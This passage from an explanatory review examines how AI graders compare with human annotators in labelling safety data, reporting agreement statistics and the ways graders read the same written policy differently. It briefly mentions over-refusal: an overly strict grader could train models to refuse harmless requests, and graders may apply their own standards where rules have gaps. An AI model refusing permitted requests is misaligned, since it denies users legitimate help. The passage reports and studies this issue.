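Methods based on written rules have since spread. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) write in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* that language models are increasingly trained from constitutions and specifications, and that other language models provide much of the training signal. None of these papers shows what share of the newest models' safety labels comes from people, and the share may differ between companies.

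People are still involved in the process. Constitutional AI kept human labels for helpfulness and relied on crowdworkers to compare the finished models. Rule-Based Rewards needed researchers to label examples for the grader. OpenAI's 2025 work on sensitive conversations relied on clinicians. In these cases, people did less routine labelling of safety pairs and spent more of their effort writing rules and checking results. With fewer human labels, each one matters more. A mistaken label among 160,000 pairs barely affects a reward model, but a mistake repeated across a few of the 518 examples could lead researchers to tune the grader wrongly for every response it scores.

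### How closely AI graders match people

Several papers from 2026 check an AI grader against a small set of human labels:

- *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable behaviour in AI systems, asked whether a response committed a particular violation from a written rubric.
- *Chain of Risk* (2026) examined the reasoning that models produce before they answer, as well as the answers themselves.
- *MUSE* (2026), a platform for safety testing, sorted responses into five levels and measured agreement at two dividing lines between them.
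- *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) asked what kind of behaviour a response showed.

| Study | AI grader and people | People with one another |
|---|---|---|
| *EUDAIMONIA* | 86.7%, kappa 0.71 | 88.9%, kappa 0.76 |
| *Chain of Risk*, reasoning only | 84.7% | 80.9% |
| *MUSE*, first dividing line | Kappa 0.61 | Kappa 0.56 |
| *MUSE*, second dividing line | Kappa 0.57 | Kappa 0.69 |
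| *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* | 68.6%, kappa 0.56 | Not measured (one rater) |

In the first three studies, the graders agreed with people roughly as well as people agreed with each other. This is a reasonable argument for using a grader in place of another annotator of the same kind, but a weaker argument that the grader follows the written policy, because people and graders can make the same mistakes. The samples are also small. The last study compared 105 responses, so its 68.6% has a margin of error of about ±9 points.

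DICES allows a comparison with a much larger group, though with older models. Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024), in *Annotation alignment*, had OpenAI's GPT-4 rate the 350 conversations for safety and compared its ratings with the average of 112 people's. The correlation was 0.61. When the researchers reduced GPT-4's ratings to "safe" or "unsafe", as the human raters' were, the correlation was 0.59, higher than 81% of individual raters' correlations with that average. GPT-4o, a newer model, did about as well as the median person.

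When GPT-4 disagreed with people, it was mostly more lenient about advice and stricter about prejudice. It accepted 27 conversations that most people considered unsafe, and in 17 of these the chatbot gave seemingly innocuous advice on a medical, legal, financial or personal matter. It objected to 21 that most people accepted, and in 15 of these the chatbot made a biased statement that people didn't find harmful, or failed to condemn one by the user. GPT-4's instructions followed those given to the annotators, but the dataset's creators had not published their guidelines in full. GPT-4 may have applied its own standards where its instructions had gaps, or the annotators may have had guidance that it lacked.

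GPT-4 also couldn't predict which of two racial groups would find a conversation less safe. So a developer who wants to know what different communities think, as in Coyne's evidence account, still needs to ask them.

A more recent comparison suggests that AI graders can be stricter than people overall. Hashemzadeh, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Dialectics of Alignment*, used GPT-4o to grade responses, then had three people review 76 that it had called safe and 76 that it had called unsafe:

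| Rater | Changed from safe to unsafe | Changed from unsafe to safe |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 of 76 | 7 of 76 |
| Second | 0 of 76 | 5 of 76 |
| Third | 3 of 76 | 15 of 76 |

On average, the raters overturned about 12% of the "unsafe" labels and 2% of the "safe" ones. The researchers call the difference statistically significant, but their p-values are for a separate score of how informative the responses were. An exact test on the safety counts gives p-values of about 0.07, 0.06 and 0.008 for the three raters, so only the third clearly differs from the grader. The finding is plausible but weak, partly because the raters were also authors of the paper and differed a good deal from one another.

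The grader in *MUSE* may also have flagged more failures than people did. It identified 94% of the responses that people had classed as "compliance", but people agreed with only 58% of its uses of that label. The grader was stricter than people if "compliance" means going along with a harmful request. Training on labels from an overly strict grader could bring back the over-refusal that led developers to drop human labels.

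### When graders read the same rules differently

The grader in the DICES comparison had only brief instructions, so Zhang and colleagues' study is a useful contrast because it gave graders a detailed policy. The researchers started with 3,307 values, such as business effectiveness and national sovereignty, and had language models write requests that set two values against each other. In one, a user wants a paragraph assuring a company's board, with no caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve its costs. The researchers collected answers from five OpenAI models and gave each answer to three graders, along with the full text of OpenAI's public policy, the Model Spec. The graders could label an answer compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous, and the researchers counted non-compliant and ambiguous answers as problems.

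| Grader | Answers flagged | Agreement with o3 | Agreement with Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 48.1% | 67.5% | 72.4% |
| o3 | 35.5% | – | 76.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.5% | 76.8% | – |

Fleiss' kappa over 5,000 answers was 0.42. Because each grader could only choose problem or no problem, the three agreement rates imply that all the graders agreed on about 58% of the answers and split two to one on the other 42%. Using the same document, a developer who relied on Claude alone would penalise about a third more answers than one who relied on o3 alone.

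How the graders' verdicts were combined mattered even more. On the requests where the OpenAI models' answers differed most, all five models' answers were judged faulty 9.7% of the time when a majority of graders had to object to an answer, and 49.4% of the time when one objection was enough.

Zhang and colleagues checked the disagreements and found that most came from different interpretations of the rules, not from oversights. When a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, the model supplied one. o3 approved the response because everything in it was accurate, while Claude graded the omission of well-established theories as a failure of accuracy. In another case, a model explained a simplified method of assessing loans. Claude accepted this as education, but o3 judged that the response needed a disclaimer that the model was not a financial professional.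 Two thoughtful people could disagree in the same ways, and more careful reading would not settle either case, because someone has to decide what the rule means.

These rates would probably be lower for ordinary safety decisions, because the researchers designed the requests to force difficult choices. Pairs of AI graders disagreed on only 10–20% of BeaverTails samples. However, preference labels matter most in difficult cases, because clear ones, such as a request for bomb-making instructions, can be judged without a detailed policy.

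A policy can also be too coarse to rank answers, even when all the graders agree. One user in a dangerous area asked how to build weapons for self-defence. All the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a gun from household items, but only some suggested other ways to stay safe. The graders found every answer compliant. A grader choosing between two such answers for a preference pair would have to use some standard of its own.

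### Whose judgement fills the gaps

The best argument for written rules is that they make mistakes easier to find and correct. If a developer finds its model giving American hotline numbers to people in other countries, it can add a proposition about the user's location, which will then apply to every response in the next training run. With human labels, the developer would have to find the affected pairs and pay for new judgements. Mu and colleagues added their rules to a reward model trained on outdated safety labels, and the resulting language model was safer and refused fewer harmless requests, without anyone relabelling the old data. Outsiders can also read the propositions and object to a particular one, as they can with written guidelines.

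An AI grader's assumptions can be harder to notice than annotators' assumptions. Suppose that three of ten annotators think a chatbot should never ask a distressed person a question. They will mark the warm reply as unsafe while the other seven accept it, and the developer will see the disagreement. If a single AI grader makes the same assumption, it will reject the warm reply every time, and the labels will show no disagreement. Mu and colleagues acknowledge that moving safety feedback from people to language models could magnify the models' biases, and suggest combining the method with human data.

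Adding more graders helps only if they differ. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* used three versions of a prompt with the same grader, and warns that agreement among them does not measure agreement with people. Models from one family could also share errors, because they may have learned from much the same data. Graders from different families are a better check if they grade well enough. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) used graders from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, which were unanimous on only about 22% of responses. If there were two possible labels each time, three graders guessing at random would be unanimous 25% of the time. Two of the graders were small, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, so the disagreement may reflect poor grading more than unclear rules.

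When capable graders disagree on a case, the split shows the policy's writers which clauses to clarify, and Zhang and colleagues recommend using it this way. The writers can decide the home-school case, add it to the policy as an example, and check whether the graders now agree. The same procedure would work with human annotators, but an AI grader can regrade thousands of old cases under the new wording the same day.

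Unanimous verdicts need checking too. If the clause about distress applies to 2% of pairs, a grader that gets only those pairs wrong will still match the gold labels on about 98% of a random sample. The developer therefore has to draw extra pairs from the rare category, as in an audit of human labels.
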